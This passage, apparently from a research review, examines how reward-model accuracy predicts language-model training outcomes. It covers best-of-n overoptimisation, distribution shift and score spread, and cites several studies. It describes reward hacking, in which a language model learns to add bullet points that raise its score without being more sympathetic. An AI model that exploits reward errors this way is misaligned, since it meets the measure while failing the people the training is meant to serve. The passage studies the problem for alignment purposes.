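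Selecting replies for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a reward model's score is the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. This model orders 75% of random pairs correctly. If it picks the best of 16 replies, the chosen reply's score is on average 2.5 above the mean, but its true reward is only 1.25 above. With 1,000 replies, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. In this example, the true reward and the overestimate both grow with the number of replies. If unusual replies have larger errors than ordinary ones, harder optimisation can make the true reward fall. Wen and colleagues derived the expected relationship between accuracy and this kind of overoptimisation under similar assumptions, and found that real reward models of similar accuracy deviated from it in quite different ways.

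The same thing can happen with bullet points. In the test comparisons, sympathetic replies may happen to have bullet points, so a reward model that scores replies only on bullet points is often right. If the language model then learns during training to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic, the accuracy measured beforehand no longer applies.

Testing on the language model's own replies should therefore help. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on an existing set of replies ordered 76% of pairs from that set correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it was to train. Reward models with this pattern tended to train language models poorly. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from taking the test replies from the language model being trained. The results may differ because Wen and colleagues varied their reward models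 by reversing preference labels at random, which makes a reward model worse on all replies, so almost any test reveals it. Razin and colleagues trained theirs on different replies, which makes each reward model accurate on different kinds of reply. Training also changes the language model's replies, so developers would need to repeat the test with new comparisons.

Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are, which affects how fast the language model learns. The algorithms make a reply more likely if it scores above the current average, and the increase grows with the margin. Scores of 0, .5 and 1 rank three replies in the same order as scores of .49, .50 and .51, but the second set barely changes how likely each reply is. In the experiments of Razin and colleagues, the spread of scores had a Pearson correlation of .83 with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training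 prompts, and a combination of spread and accuracy reached .94. Their perfectly accurate reward model with closely spaced scores produced worse results than less accurate ones. Accuracy matters more in long training, when the language model has time to learn from the reward model's errors.

Wrong rankings also differ in how much harm they do. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model, that errors about very improbable replies have almost no effect. Some errors help. Suppose the best reply has a true reward of 1 but is rare, a mediocre one has .8 and is common, and all others have −1. A language model trained on the true reward concentrates on the mediocre reply first and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre reply −1, the language model moves straight to the best one.

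They used these results to adjust the accuracy score. Suppose a reward model gives a language model's replies an average score of .3, and people prefer reply P to reply Q. If the reward model gives P .1 and Q .2, ordinary accuracy counts a mistake, but the adjusted version does not, because Q is below average and training will generally make it rarer. If Q had a score of .6, both versions would count the mistake. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the outcome of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that outcome also stayed below .4.
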